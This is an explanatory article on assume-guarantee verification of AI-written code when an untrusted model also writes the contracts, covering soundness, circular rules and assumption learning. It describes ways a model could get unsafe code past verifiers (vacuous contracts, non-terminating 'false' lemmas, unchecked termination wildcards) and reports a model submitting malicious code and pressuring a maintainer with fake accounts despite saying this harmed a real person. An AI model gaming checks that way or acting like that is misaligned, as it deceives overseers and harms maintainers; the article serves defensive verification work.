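# Assume-guarantee verification of AI-written code when an untrusted model also writes the contracts

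## Contracts, verifiers and untrusted authors

Assume-guarantee verification proves that a program is safe by splitting it into parts and checking each part on its own. Each part has a contract that states what it requires from the code around it and what it then delivers. A tool called a verifier checks that each part meets its contract and that the contracts together are enough to make the whole program safe. Experts used to write most contracts by hand. In a growing number of research tools, a large language model writes them, and often a language model wrote the code as well. When the code and its contracts come from the same source, it is no longer obvious that passing the verifier's checks means the program is safe.

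The problem is practical in 2026. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a software company that had set its engineers the goal of doubling their output with AI. They found that the volume of proposed code changes grew 3.1-fold while the pool of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, and that the share of changes with any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share of changes that engineers later reverted did not rise. In *Investigating Alignment Failures in AISI's Incident*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) describes a July 2026 cybersecurity test in which Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

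### A function and its contract

A safety property is a statement that some bad thing never happens while a program runs. For example, the program never reads memory outside its own buffers, or two processes never enter the same critical section at once. A violation always occurs at a definite point in a run, so a single bad run refutes the property. Satisfying safety properties doesn't show that a program does anything useful, since a program that does nothing satisfies many of them.

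The C function below turns four consecutive bytes of memory into one number. It does the same job as a helper that *Agentic Model Checking* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adapts from VibeOS, an AI-generated software project.

```c
uint32_t read_u32(const uint8_t *p) {
    return p[0] + 256u * p[1] + 65536u * p[2] + 16777216u * p[3];
}
```

The argument `p` is an address, and `p[0]` to `p[3]` are the four bytes that start there. The function doesn't check whether those bytes exist. If `p` points at the last three bytes of a buffer, reading `p[3]` runs past the end, and the program may crash or read data that belongs to something else.

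A precondition records the missing requirement that `p` must point to at least four readable bytes. A postcondition guarantees that the result is the number encoded by the four bytes at `p`, lowest byte first. Together they form the contract. Any code that calls `read_u32` must establish the precondition at the point of the call, and the function must deliver the postcondition whenever the precondition holds. If a caller breaks the precondition, the contract guarantees nothing about what happens next.

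### What a verifier does

*Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) divides formal verification into three jobs: building a mathematical model of the code, writing a formal statement of what the code should do, and proving that the model satisfies the statement. Software can do much of the first and third jobs automatically. The second has traditionally needed human experts, but language models are now taking it over.

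Given a function and its contract, a verifier assumes the precondition and works through the code with symbols in place of concrete values. It builds a logical formula that is true exactly for inputs that meet the precondition but cause an error during execution or violate the postcondition at the end. A program called a solver then searches for values that make the formula true. If none exist, the function passes. This is much stronger than testing because one formula covers all of the about 4.3 billion values that four bytes can hold, while a test covers one.

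If the solver does find values, they make up a counterexample, which is a concrete execution that violates the statement being checked. Suppose the precondition of `read_u32` required only that `p` is not null (the address C reserves for "points at nothing"). In a counterexample, `p` could be non-null but point to only three readable bytes, so the reads of `p[0]`, `p[1]` and `p[2]` succeed and the read of `p[3]` falls outside the buffer. Both a programmer and a language model can follow such a trace step by step.

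Much of the prominence of counterexamples comes from model checking, a form of verification by exhaustive automated search. Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States and Joseph Sifakis in France founded model checking in the early 1980s. In their Turing Award lecture (Emerson, Clarke and Sifakis, *Turing Lecture*), Clarke remarks that some people use model checking only for its counterexamples.

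### Why checking everything at once fails

Giving the verifier the whole program and a single safety property works for small programs. Larger programs run into state explosion, the rapid growth in the number of situations a program can be in.

A state of a running program consists of the value of every variable and the current position in the code. A counter with n bits has 2ⁿ states, so a single 32-bit counter has more than four billion. If n processes run side by side and each has m states, the combined system can have mⁿ states. Ten processes with ten states each can have ten billion combined states, and an eleventh process raises that to a hundred billion. According to Emerson, a checker that lists states one by one can comfortably handle around a million. Researchers have since found compact ways to represent huge sets of states, which let checkers handle far more. But Emerson and colleagues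 note that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no algorithm avoids the problem in the worst case.

In ordinary C code, the explosion appears as a formula that grows too large for the solver. Bounded model checking, a common technique, copies the body of each loop once per iteration up to a fixed limit. A loop of ten iterations inside another loop of ten therefore produces a hundred copies of the inner body, and every function call adds the body of the called function. Pirzada, Wang and colleagues (2026), who present *ConVer*, a verification tool for C programs, judge that formal verification remains largely inaccessible for programs of more than a few hundred lines. They blame this growth and the expert labour needed to write contracts by hand.

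Contracts limit the growth because, once the verifier has shown that `read_u32` meets its contract, it can check every caller against the contract without the function's body. *PolyVer* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to systems that mix programming languages, where a single encoding of the whole system can become prohibitively large. A C verifier checks the C functions, a Rust verifier checks the Rust functions, and a third tool checks the whole system using only the contracts.

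Because a contract leaves out detail, it usually allows more behaviour than the real code can produce. A check that relies on contracts can therefore fail because of an execution that could never happen, called a spurious counterexample. A person or program then has to decide whether the counterexample exposes a real bug or only a loose contract.

### Sound, complete and trusted

A verification method is sound if its pass verdicts are always true. It is complete if it can prove every true property in its scope. A method can lack either property without lacking the other. An unsound method may pass code that violates its contract, whereas an incomplete method may fail to verify code that satisfies it.

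A function that returns `x + 1` for a 32-bit unsigned number `x` might have the postcondition that the result is larger than `x`. A tool that treats machine numbers as ordinary whole numbers passes this function, because adding one to a whole number always makes it larger. But on a real machine, 4,294,967,295 plus one wraps round to zero. The tool is unsound, and its user now wrongly believes the function is correct and has a reason to stop looking for the bug. Chen and colleagues point to an addition operation in Rust that stays at the maximum value instead of wrapping, so a correct translation depends on the exact operation and the type of the number.

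An incomplete tool does less damage. One step of Clover, a system that checks AI-written programs for consistency, asks a prover to show that two contracts are equivalent. A successful proof shows that they are, but the prover has limits and can fail on equivalent contracts. The user then learns nothing but is not misled. BMC-Agent, the tool that Sun and colleagues present in *Agentic Model Checking*, records unresolved timeouts and internal errors as "inconclusive", separate from both a pass and a counterexample.

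An incomplete verifier may return no answer for a correct contract. The author will then probably rewrite the contract until the verifier returns one, and the new version may be weaker than the original.

Even a sound method has a trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for a pass verdict to be true. It normally includes the translation of the code into logic, the solver, the compiler and the safety property. Only a mistake in the trusted base can make an unsafe program pass, though mistakes elsewhere can waste time or block a proof.

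Much therefore depends on whether the language model is part of the trusted base. Pirzada and colleagues place it outside because the model only proposes contracts and the verifier checks them, so soundness depends on the verifier alone. This is right only for the parts of the model's output that are later checked. If the model also wrote the safety property, no verifier can establish that it is the property the users needed, so the model becomes part of the trusted base. The verifier's settings matter too. In BMC-Agent, a language model selects which optional checks to run on each function, including the check for integer overflow, and a pass without that check gives no information about overflow.

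### Three ways to be untrusted

An author is untrusted if its output is accepted only after a check. The author may be a person, a program or a language model, and there are three reasons not to trust it.

The author may simply be mistaken. Sun and colleagues describe a recurring pattern in systems code written by language models, in which public helper functions such as `read_u32` omit the bounds check but every existing caller happens to pass a safe buffer. The code works on well-formed input but fails on crafted input. Verifiers are good at finding such errors, but they help much less when the same misunderstanding ends up in both the code and the contract, since the two then agree. BMC-Agent therefore drafts a contract from a function's call sites as well as its body, because a contract inferred from the body alone can record a bug as the intended behaviour.

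The author may instead be selected for passing the check, which requires no intention on its part. A process that discards failing proposals keeps all the others, including those that pass only because their contracts are too weak. For example, a full contract for a function that returns the largest element of a list requires the result to be at least as large as every element and to be in the list. Without the second requirement, a function that always returns the largest number the machine can represent also passes. Suppose that 2% of a model's proposals have contracts that are too weak in some such way, and pass regardless. If no correct proposal turns up first, fifty attempts give a 64% chance of accepting one of these.

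Tool builders already take precautions against this. In *Clover*, Sun and colleagues guard against trivial contracts by having a language model rebuild the code from the contract alone, then comparing the result with the original. *AutoFraming* (2026) describes a tool that generates frame conditions, the part of a contract that lists which memory a function may change. Its language model may revise a contract after a failed check, but it may not delete or weaken the frame conditions to make the check pass.

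Finally, the author may be hostile and choose the code and contract together so that a harmful program passes verification. "Hostile" here describes what the code would do to the people who accept it, whatever the author's motive. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, Mythos 5 acted to complete the hacking exercise it had been set, but the project would still have received malicious code.

Questioning an untrusted model is a poor substitute for checking its work. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the episode in simulation, adding up to sixteen pieces of information to the model's notes that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. The more they added, the more often the model said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Even with all sixteen,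 it continued the attack in every sample they observed.

If a check is sound and tests the right property, code that passes has that property, whoever wrote it. The kind of author matters only where the check has a gap. A mistaken author hits the gap by chance, repeated selection will hit it given enough attempts, and a hostile author can go straight to it. An error rate from benchmark programs is therefore decent evidence about mistakes but weak evidence about an attacker, who would pick the rare program on which the verifier gives the wrong answer.

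### The loop

Verification starts with a program and a top-level property, which is a safety statement about the whole program. A contract generator, which may be a person, an algorithm or a language model, writes a contract for each function. The verifier then runs a component check on each function, comparing its code with its contract. It also runs a system check, which replaces the functions with their contracts and tests whether the top-level property holds. If every check passes, it follows by the assume-guarantee rule that the whole program has the property.

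Usually a check fails at first, and the verifier returns a counterexample. If a component check fails, the code does not satisfy its contract, so either the code has a bug or the contract is too strong. If the system check fails, the contracts allow an execution that violates the top-level property, so either the real program can also violate it or some contract is too weak. ConVer therefore prompts its language model to weaken contracts after a component failure and strengthen them after a system failure. A usable contract must be weak enough for the code to satisfy and strong enough, together with the other contracts, to guarantee the top-level property.

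Sun and colleagues take `read_u32` through one round of this. BMC-Agent first proposes the precondition that `p` is not null. The component check returns the counterexample with too few readable bytes. The tool finds no caller in the program that could supply such an address, so it treats the counterexample as a sign that the precondition is too weak and strengthens it to require four readable bytes. The function now passes, but its callers must be shown to always provide those four bytes. In the example they do, provided that the buffer is as long as its stated length, because the packet parser rejects any packet shorter than eight bytes before reading.

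The rounds continue until all checks pass, a counterexample proves to be real, or the budget runs out. ConVer allows up to ten rounds of revision and then reports the result as inconclusive.

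## The assume-guarantee rule and why it does not ask who wrote the assumption

The last step of the refinement loop uses a rule of inference to conclude that a program is safe once all the checks pass. The idea behind the rule goes back at least to a 1949 talk in which Alan Turing proposed that programmers write down assertions "which can be checked individually", so that the correctness of the whole program follows easily from them (Apt and Olderog, *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic*, 2019).

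In 1969 Tony Hoare introduced the notation now written {P} S {Q}, for a program S with precondition P and postcondition Q. It suits a program that computes a result and stops, but not components that run side by side and exchange messages, because each depends on how the others behave throughout the run. Jayadev Misra and Mani Chandy, and separately Cliff Jones, extended Hoare's method to such components in 1981. In *Open Systems in TLA* (1994), Abadi and Lamport credit Misra and Chandy with the first theorem they know of that covers components with circular assumptions. They credit Amir Pnueli as the first to write assumptions and guarantees in temporal logic, a logic for statements about what happens over time.

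### The triple

*Learning to divide and conquer* (Păsăreanu, Giannakopoulou and colleagues, 2008) writes the basic statement as a triple ⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩, where M is a component, A is an assumption about the component's environment and P is a property. The triple is true if every system that contains M and satisfies A also satisfies P. Because it is conditional on A, it can be true even when the actual environment does not satisfy A.

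The running example is a communication channel with two components. Input accepts an item from outside, sends it to Output and waits for an acknowledgement before accepting another. Output waits for an item, delivers it and then acknowledges. The property P is that inputs and deliveries alternate, starting with an input. Input can't guarantee this alone, because it doesn't control when deliveries happen. But suppose the assumption A is that "send", "deliver" and "acknowledge" repeat in that order. Then Input does satisfy P, because exactly one delivery happens between accepting one item and accepting the next.

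A model checker can test such a triple by running M, A and a monitor for P in step. The monitor enters an error state at the first violation of P, so the triple is true exactly when no run reaches that state. This takes less computation than checking M with its full environment, because A describes only what M can observe of that environment.

### The rule and its proof

The simplest assume-guarantee rule has two premises:

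```
1.   ⟨A⟩    M1        ⟨P⟩      M1 satisfies P, assuming A
2.   ⟨true⟩ M2        ⟨A⟩      M2 satisfies A, assuming nothing
     -------------------------
     ⟨true⟩ M1 ‖ M2   ⟨P⟩      M1 and M2 together satisfy P
```

If A is M2's contract, premise 2 is the component check from the refinement loop and premise 1 is the system check.

The proof compares sets of traces, where a trace is the sequence of visible events in a run up to some moment. Let L(X) be the set of traces that X allows, where X may be a component, an assumption or a property. X places no restriction on events it has no part in. When M1 and M2 run together, both must allow everything that happens, so the traces of the combined system are exactly those in both L(M1) and L(M2). Premise 1 is then L(A) ∩ L(M1) ⊆ L(P), and premise 2 is L(M2) ⊆ L(A).

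Any trace t of the combined system is in both L(M1) and L(M2). Since t is in L(M2), it is also in L(A) by premise 2. It is then in both L(M1) and L(A), so by premise 1 it is in L(P). Therefore every trace of the combined system satisfies P.

The proof uses A only through the two premises, so the conclusion follows from them even if A doesn't describe what the designer intended. A could be written by a hostile author or generated at random. The same isn't true of P, which appears in the conclusion and therefore stays in the trusted base.

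The proof requires A to mean the same thing in both premises. A tool that translates A into one logic to check M1 and into another to check M2 could give A two different meanings, and t might then satisfy the second version of A without satisfying the first. Tools such as PolyVer, which sends C and Rust functions to different verifiers, face this risk. The translation therefore belongs to the trusted base, even though A does not.

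The rule is also complete. If M1 and M2 together satisfy P, then M2 itself can serve as A, so a usable assumption always exists. But choosing M2 saves no work, because premise 2 becomes trivial and premise 1 becomes the original problem. The difficulty is finding an A that is much simpler than M2 and still strong enough for premise 1.

### What a wrong assumption does

If an author chooses A to try to get an unsafe system through the rule, any choice that makes one premise easier to satisfy makes the other harder. An assumption that allows no behaviour makes premise 1 vacuously true, but M2 then fails premise 2 as soon as it does anything. An assumption that allows everything makes premise 2 trivial, but M1 must then satisfy P whatever M2 does. Using P itself as the assumption makes premise 1 true for any M1, but M2 must then guarantee P alone.

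Păsăreanu and colleagues show both kinds of failure on the channel. One of their candidate assumptions allows sends and acknowledgements but no deliveries. Premise 1 fails, and the counterexample is an input, a send, an acknowledgement and a second input, with no delivery between the two inputs. They also replace Output with a variant that can accept several items before delivering anything. An assumption that worked for the original Output now fails premise 2. The channel is still safe, because Input never sends a second item before the first acknowledgement, and a better assumption would have allowed a proof.

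The weakest assumption makes the limits on A precise. For a given M1 and P, it is the assumption A_w such that, for every M2, M1 and M2 together satisfy P if and only if M2 satisfies A_w. A_w allows a sequence of events at the interface exactly when M1 can't violate P while taking part in that sequence. For the channel, A_w allows anything after two sends in a row, since Input never produces them.

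An assumption passes premise 1 only if it allows nothing that A_w forbids, and it passes premise 2 only if it allows everything M2 can do. Measured on the events at the interface, a successful A must therefore satisfy

L(M2) ⊆ L(A) ⊆ L(A_w).

If the combined system is unsafe, M2 has a trace outside L(A_w), and no A can contain that trace while staying inside L(A_w). So however many assumptions a model proposes for an unsafe program, all of them will fail, provided that the checks are sound and P stays fixed. If the model may also revise P, the argument no longer applies.

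### More than two components

For n components, the rule applies repeatedly, with each assumption serving as the property that the next component must guarantee:

```
⟨A1⟩      M1      ⟨P⟩
⟨A2⟩      M2      ⟨A1⟩
  ...
⟨An-1⟩    Mn-1    ⟨An-2⟩
⟨true⟩    Mn      ⟨An-1⟩
-------------------------------
⟨true⟩    M1 ‖ M2 ‖ ... ‖ Mn    ⟨P⟩
```

The proof starts with Mn, which guarantees An-1 without any assumption. Mn-1 and Mn together therefore guarantee An-2, and so on up to P. Each check involves one component, one assumption and one monitor. Ten components with ten states each can have ten billion combined states. If P and every assumption also have ten states, each of the ten checks covers at most 10 × 10 × 11 = 1,100 states, where the eleventh monitor state is the error state. The saving disappears if the assumptions have to be as detailed as the components they describe.

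A component may appear in the chain more than once. Păsăreanu and colleagues describe a version in which M1 is at both ends. M1 first guarantees a basic property without any assumption, the other components build on that guarantee, and M1 then uses their guarantees to establish P. This handles many systems in which two components depend on each other, as long as one of them can provide the first guarantee without an assumption.

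Dardik and Kang (2025), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, apply the two-premise rule to protocols with any number of participants, which a model checker can't handle by listing states. The usual method for such protocols is to find an inductive invariant, a formula that is true at the start, stays true after every possible step and implies the safety property. These formulas become complicated because every step of the whole system has to preserve them. Dardik and Kang look for a separate invariant for each component, which only that component's steps need to preserve while the assumption holds. The separate invariants, joined by "and", form an inductive invariant for the whole system.

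Their small example is a protocol for committing a database transaction. Each of several resource managers reports when it is prepared to commit. A transaction manager orders them to commit if all have reported, and to abort otherwise. A resource manager may also abort on its own before it reports. The safety property is that no resource manager commits while another aborts. Dardik and Kang call the assumption that links the two sides a bridge formula. It has two parts: no commit happens until every resource manager has prepared, and the transaction manager never orders both a commit and an abort.

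Premise 1 then follows from the two ways a resource manager can abort. If it aborted on its own, it never prepared, so no resource manager can have committed. If it aborted on instruction, the transaction manager never ordered a commit. For premise 2, the transaction manager satisfies the bridge formula by recording which resource managers have prepared and never changing its first decision.

As an illustration, Dardik and Kang also prove that the resource managers are consistent if none of them ever aborts. That triple is true, but it doesn't help prove the protocol safe, because resource managers can abort on their own, so nothing establishes the assumption. In a larger case study, the method produced an invariant for an industrial protocol used at the database company MongoDB. The search was only partly automatic, but Dardik and Kang report that no existing fully automatic method could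 handle the protocol.

### When components assume each other

In a chain, at least one component's guarantee does not depend on any other component. Engineers often reason in a circle instead, arguing that the sender behaves correctly as long as the receiver does, and that the receiver behaves correctly as long as the sender does. Whether this reasoning is valid depends on what the components guarantee.

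Abadi and Lamport (1995), in *Conjoining Specifications*, explain this with two simple components. In a slightly simplified version, C and D each display a number that starts at 0. At every step, each replaces its number with the one the other displayed a step earlier.

C can guarantee that its number stays 0 if D's does, and D can guarantee that its number stays 0 if C's does. Both numbers do stay 0, by induction over time. Both are 0 at the start, and if both have been 0 up to step n, then each component copies a 0, so both are 0 at step n + 1.

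Now suppose C guarantees that its number eventually becomes 1, assuming that D's does, and D guarantees the same in return. Both guarantees are again correct, because if either number ever became 1, the other component would copy it. But in the combined system both numbers stay at 0 forever. Abadi and Lamport call such failures "sins of omission". Neither component violates its guarantee at any particular moment, so there is no first violation for an induction to rule out.

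Even for safety properties, circular proofs are unsound if a contract is read as a plain "if A, then P". Suppose two components write to a shared log, and each has the contract "if the log never contains a password, then the log never contains a password". Any code meets this contract, including code that writes passwords to the log. A hostile author could use such contracts to get any code past a tool that accepted circular proofs on this reading.

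Abadi and Lamport's *Open Systems in TLA* fixes this by requiring the guarantee to last one step longer than the assumption. If the assumption has held for the first n states of a run, the guarantee must hold for the first n + 1. The log contract now fails its check, because a component can write a password after n clean states. C and D still pass when they promise to stay at 0. Under this stronger requirement, circular reasoning is sound for safety properties, and the proof again does not depend on who wrote the contracts.

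### Recursive functions

The same distinction applies to functions that call each other. In *Composing Specifications* (1993), Abadi and Lamport read Hoare's {P} S {Q} as an assume-guarantee statement. The assumption is that the environment starts S only when P is true, and the guarantee is that S finishes only when Q is true. Both are safety properties, and neither requires S to finish. This is partial correctness. Total correctness also requires S to finish.

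Under partial correctness, mutually recursive functions may rely on each other's contracts. The documentation for Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, gives the example of two functions that test whether a number is even or odd. `even(n)` returns true if n is 0 and `odd(n-1)` otherwise, while `odd(n)` returns false if n is 0 and `even(n-1)` otherwise. To check either body, the verifier assumes the other function's contract.

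Induction on call depth justifies the rule. Any call that returns has finitely many levels of nested calls. A call with no nested calls meets its contract because its body passed the component check without relying on any other function. A call with k levels below it relies only on calls with fewer levels, which meet their contracts by the induction hypothesis. For errors in the middle of a call, such as a read outside a buffer, the induction is over time instead and shows that no function can be the first to break its contract.

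But contracts can't establish termination in this circular way. Consider this broken version, in which the argument never gets smaller:

```
even(n):   return not odd(n)      // contract: true exactly when n is even
odd(n):    return not even(n)     // contract: true exactly when n is odd
```

Each body is correct if the other function meets its contract, so both pass a check for partial correctness. But neither function ever returns, because each waits for the other, just as C and D each wait for the other to produce a 1.

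The standard remedy is a termination measure, a quantity that has a lower bound and gets smaller with every recursive call. It replaces the circular argument with an induction that has a definite starting point. In the working version of `even` and `odd`, n itself works as the measure. Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, checks the measure at every call within a group of mutually recursive functions (see the page on the *decreases* clause in its guide).

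For ordinary code, leaving out the termination check is often reasonable. *Termination*, a tutorial page for the Go verifier Gobra, describes a function that loops forever and has the postcondition "false". The function passes verification because a postcondition only has to be true when the function returns. Its caller can then prove anything, such as that the result equals 1. This leads to no false conclusion about a real run, because the program never gets past the call.

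In a verifier, a lemma is a function that exists only to help with a proof, and the compiler removes it from the finished program. Suppose a lemma has the postcondition "false" and a body that simply calls the lemma again. Without a termination check, it would pass for the same reason as Gobra's endless loop. If a programmer or a language model called it just before `read_u32` reads past the end of a buffer, the verifier would conclude that execution never reaches the read and report no error. But unlike the loop, the lemma call is absent from the compiled program, so the program would perform the bad read.

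This is why Dafny, as described in the *Specifications* chapter of its reference manual, lets programmers skip the termination proof for loops and compiled methods but not for lemmas. Gobra likewise requires termination measures for functions that exist only for the proof, but it also has a wildcard measure that tells the verifier to assume termination without checking it. Gobra's tutorial uses the wildcard on a faulty Fibonacci function that calls itself with an unchanged argument, and the verifier then wrongly accepts that a client of the function terminates. It matters who wrote this assumption, because no second premise tests it. A tool that accepts contracts from an untrusted author needs to reject such annotations or have someone else justify them.

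### Why circular rules still need a good guess

Circular rules usually come with a side condition, an extra requirement that excludes invalid circular arguments such as the password log. In *Compositional Circular Assume-Guarantee Rules Cannot Be Sound and Complete* (2003), Maier proves that, for the usual ways of modelling systems, no circular rule can be sound, compositional and complete at once. A rule is compositional if neither its premises nor its side condition requires looking at both components together. It is complete, in Maier's sense, if the side condition is true whenever the premises and the conclusion are true, so that the rule never rejects a valid argument.

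A family of simple machines, adapted from one of Maier's examples, shows why. For each whole number n, machine n prints the letter a repeatedly and may switch to printing b's only after exactly n a's. Two machines running together must print the same letter at each step. Machines 3 and 5 together print only a's, because they can never switch at the same step, but two copies of machine 3 can both switch after three a's.

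Let each machine's contract guarantee that the output contains only a's, assuming that the output contains only a's. Both premises are trivially true for every pair of machines, so the side condition alone must accept every pair with different numbers and reject every pair with the same number. Suppose it applies ten yes-or-no tests to the second machine. There are at most 1,024 possible sets of answers but infinitely many machines, so two different machines must produce the same answers. If those are machines 3 and 5, the side condition can't distinguish the safe pair (3, 5) from the unsafe pair (3, 3). It either accepts both, which makes the rule unsound, or rejects both, which makes it incomplete. The same argument holds for any finite number of tests.

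Yet Namjoshi and Trefler, in *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning Methods* (2010), present a circular, compositional rule and prove it sound and complete. The two results are compatible because they use different definitions of "complete". For Namjoshi and Trefler, a rule is complete if every true property has a proof, and whoever writes the proof may add auxiliary assertions, which are extra statements about the components that don't appear in the property. Maier takes the statements in the premises as given. He discusses the first version of their work, from 2000, and concludes that any sound, compositional circular rule that is complete in their sense must use auxiliary assertions.

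In their rule, each component has a main guarantee, g1 or g2, and an auxiliary assertion, h1 or h2. If g2 and h2 have held at all earlier steps, the first component must satisfy h1 at the current step, and must also satisfy g1 if h2 holds at the current step. The second component must meet the same condition with the indices swapped. For machines 3 and 5, h1 can state that any switch to b comes after exactly three a's, and h2 that it comes after exactly five. Both checks then succeed. The numbers three and five come from looking at these particular machines, whereas Maier's side condition has to rely on tests chosen before the machines are seen.

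Namjoshi and Trefler give a more program-like example, in which two programs juggle four tokens, one in each hand. The property to prove is that both left hands are always full. Each left hand receives its next token from the other program's right hand, but the property doesn't cover right hands, so an earlier circular rule without auxiliary assertions can't prove it. The proof succeeds once assertions are added that the right hands are also full. Maier's theorem implies that no fixed list of separate tests on the components can replace the search for such assertions.

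Namjoshi and Trefler show how to turn any proof that uses their circular rule into one that uses the non-circular, two-premise rule, and the reverse. The assumption A in the resulting two-premise proof is a formula built from the circular proof's guarantees and auxiliary assertions. A tool that supports only the two-premise rule, as Dardik and Kang's does for now, can therefore still prove every property that the circular rule can prove in this setting, although the assumptions it needs may be harder to find and read.

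## Counterexample-guided refinement when the assumption is computed from the code

Until the early 2000s, users of the two-premise rule usually had to write the assumption A by hand. Researchers then found two ways to compute it. One learns A from answers to questions about the first component, M1. The other builds A by simplifying the second component, M2, and adds detail only when a check fails. This second approach adapts counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR), a technique for checking a whole system at once.

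### Abstract, check, replay, split

*Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2000) describes a loop that starts with an over-approximation of the system, which allows everything the real system can do and perhaps more. To build it, the tool sorts the system's states into groups and treats each group as a single state. One group can lead to another if at least one state in the first can step to a state in the second. Every real run has a counterpart in this abstract system, but the abstract system can also have runs that the real one doesn't. A traffic light, for example, cycles through red, green and yellow. If the tool merges green and yellow into a state called "go", the abstract light can stay on "go" forever, although the real light always returns to red.

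The first grouping comes from the program text. Two states share a group if every condition in the program and the property has the same truth value in both. In one of Clarke and colleagues' examples, the variables x and y can each be 0, 1 or 2, and the program tests only whether x = y, x < y or y = 2. The nine states fall into five groups. For instance, (0, 0) and (1, 1) belong together because all three tests give the same results on both.

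A model checker then checks the property on the abstract system. If no abstract run violates the property, no real run does either. If an abstract run violates it, the model checker returns that run as a sequence of groups, and the tool must check whether a real run follows the same sequence.

It does this by replaying the sequence on the real system, tracking every state that a real run could have reached so far. Clarke and colleagues illustrate this with twelve states in four groups of three: {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6}, {7, 8, 9} and {10, 11, 12}. The abstract counterexample visits the groups in that order. In the replay, real runs can start in any state of the first group and reach any state of the second, but in the third group they reach only state 9, which has no step into the fourth, so the counterexample is spurious. It arose because state 7, which no real run reaches, has a step into the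 fourth group, and the abstraction treated 7 and 9 as the same state.

The tool therefore splits the third group so that 7 and 9 are in different groups, and checks the property again. State 8 could go with either. When states combine several variables, there are many such choices, and Clarke and colleagues prove that finding the smallest suitable split is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. They use a faster method that may create more groups than necessary. The extra groups take time to check but can't cause a false pass, because every grouping gives an over-approximation.

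The loop ends because the system has finitely many states and a group with only one state can't be split. Clarke and colleagues tested the method on a Fujitsu multimedia processor design with about 500 registers, which two existing model checkers had failed to verify. After three refinements, their tool found a previously unknown bug.

### Learning the assumption with L*

*Learning Assumptions for Compositional Verification* (Cobleigh, Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu, 2003) automated the search for A with L*, a general-purpose learning algorithm that Angluin published in 1987 and Rivest and Schapire later improved. L* learns an unknown set of event sequences by sending two kinds of query to another program, called the teacher. In a membership query, L* sends a sequence and the teacher checks whether it belongs to the set. In a conjecture, L* sends a state machine and the teacher checks whether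 it accepts exactly the sequences in the set. If it doesn't, the teacher returns a sequence on which the machine and the set differ.

Here the unknown set is L(A_w), the sequences allowed by the weakest assumption. To answer a membership query, the teacher model-checks M1 with the given sequence as its only environment and answers yes if M1 can't violate P.

The teacher can't compare a conjecture with A_w directly, because A_w is still unknown. It uses the two premises instead:

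1. It checks whether M1 satisfies P under the proposed A. If not, A allows a sequence that A_w forbids, and L* has to remove it.
2. It then checks whether M2 satisfies A. If so, both premises are true and the system is safe.
3. If M2 doesn't satisfy A, it has a trace that A forbids. The teacher replays that trace on M1. If M1 violates P, the system is unsafe and the search ends. Otherwise A_w allows the trace, and L* has to add it.

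In the channel example from the previous section, M1 is Input, M2 is Output, and P is the Order property that inputs and deliveries alternate, starting with an input. The events at the interface are "send", "deliver" and "acknowledge". L* keeps the answers to its membership queries in a table, part of which looks like this after the second round:

| Events so far | Allowed? | Still allowed if "acknowledge" follows? |
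|---|---|---|
| none | yes | yes |
| send | yes | no |
| acknowledge | yes | yes |
| deliver | no | no |

L* treats two sequences as leading to the same state if their rows are identical. In the first round, the table has only the "Allowed?" column, so the first three rows are identical and the first guess has a single state. This guess is the assumption from the previous section that allows no deliveries, and it fails premise 1. In the counterexample, an acknowledgement directly follows a send. L* uses this counterexample to add the last column, which separates "send" from "none". The second guess has two states and passes both premises.

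Cobleigh and colleagues use a variant of Output that accepts several items in a row. With this variant, the second guess fails premise 2 and L* runs for two more rounds. Its fourth guess has four states and is A_w. Each guess has more states than the last, but Păsăreanu and colleagues point out that a later guess doesn't necessarily allow everything an earlier one did.

L* already generates contracts that are accepted only after a check. Three of its four guesses for the variant are wrong, and each wrong guess adds a round but cannot make the verdict wrong. Another generator, such as a language model, could replace L* without making the method unsound, but the search would no longer be guaranteed to end.

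If the smallest deterministic state machine for A_w has n states, L* makes at most n − 1 wrong guesses. On the channel, A_w has five states, counting the error state, so L* makes at most four. The number of membership queries grows at most in proportion to kn² + n log m, where k is the number of interface events and m is the length of the longest counterexample. Once L* reaches A_w, premise 1 is true by definition. Checking premise 2 then either succeeds or yields a trace of M2 that A_w forbids, which is a real violation.

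The bound requires the teacher to answer every question correctly. All membership answers must describe the same A_w, and every counterexample to a guess must be a sequence on which the guess and A_w differ. L* adds a state whenever the answers distinguish two sequences that it had treated as equivalent. With correct answers, L* never needs more states than the number of distinct states in A_w, but wrong answers can create false distinctions, and L* may then add states without limit. A wrong membership answer can also make the tool report a false violation, but it can't make an unsafe system pass as long as the two premise checks are sound. For finite-state components, a model checker can answer all these questions exactly.

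### Building the assumption from M2

AGAR, short for assume-guarantee abstraction refinement, builds the assumption A by grouping M2's states, as CEGAR does. *Automated Assume-Guarantee Reasoning by Abstraction Refinement* (Bobaru, Păsăreanu and Giannakopoulou, 2008) makes two main changes to CEGAR. First, A records only the events at the interface and hides M2's internal actions. Second, the counterexamples come from checking M1, but the tool uses them to refine A, its abstraction of M2.

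AGAR only has to check premise 1, because premise 2 holds by construction. Whenever M2 can move from one state to another with some interface event, A can move between the corresponding groups with the same event. A can therefore follow any run of M2 step by step, so L(M2) ⊆ L(A).

On the channel, AGAR needs two rounds:

```
Output:     0 --send--> 1      1 --deliver--> 2          2 --acknowledge--> 0

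A, round 1: {0,1,2} --send, deliver or acknowledge--> {0,1,2}

A, round 2: {0,2} --send--> {1}
            {1} --deliver--> {0,2}
            {0,2} --acknowledge--> {0,2}
```

In the first round, all three states of Output are in one group, so A allows every event at any time. Premise 1 fails, and the counterexample is a single "deliver" (the papers call this event "output"), which violates Order because no input came before it.

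AGAR replays this counterexample on Output. Output starts in state 0, where it can only receive a "send", so the counterexample is spurious. A allowed the delivery because it groups state 0 with state 1, which can deliver. AGAR therefore splits the group into {1}, which can deliver, and {0, 2}, which can't, and recomputes the steps between groups.

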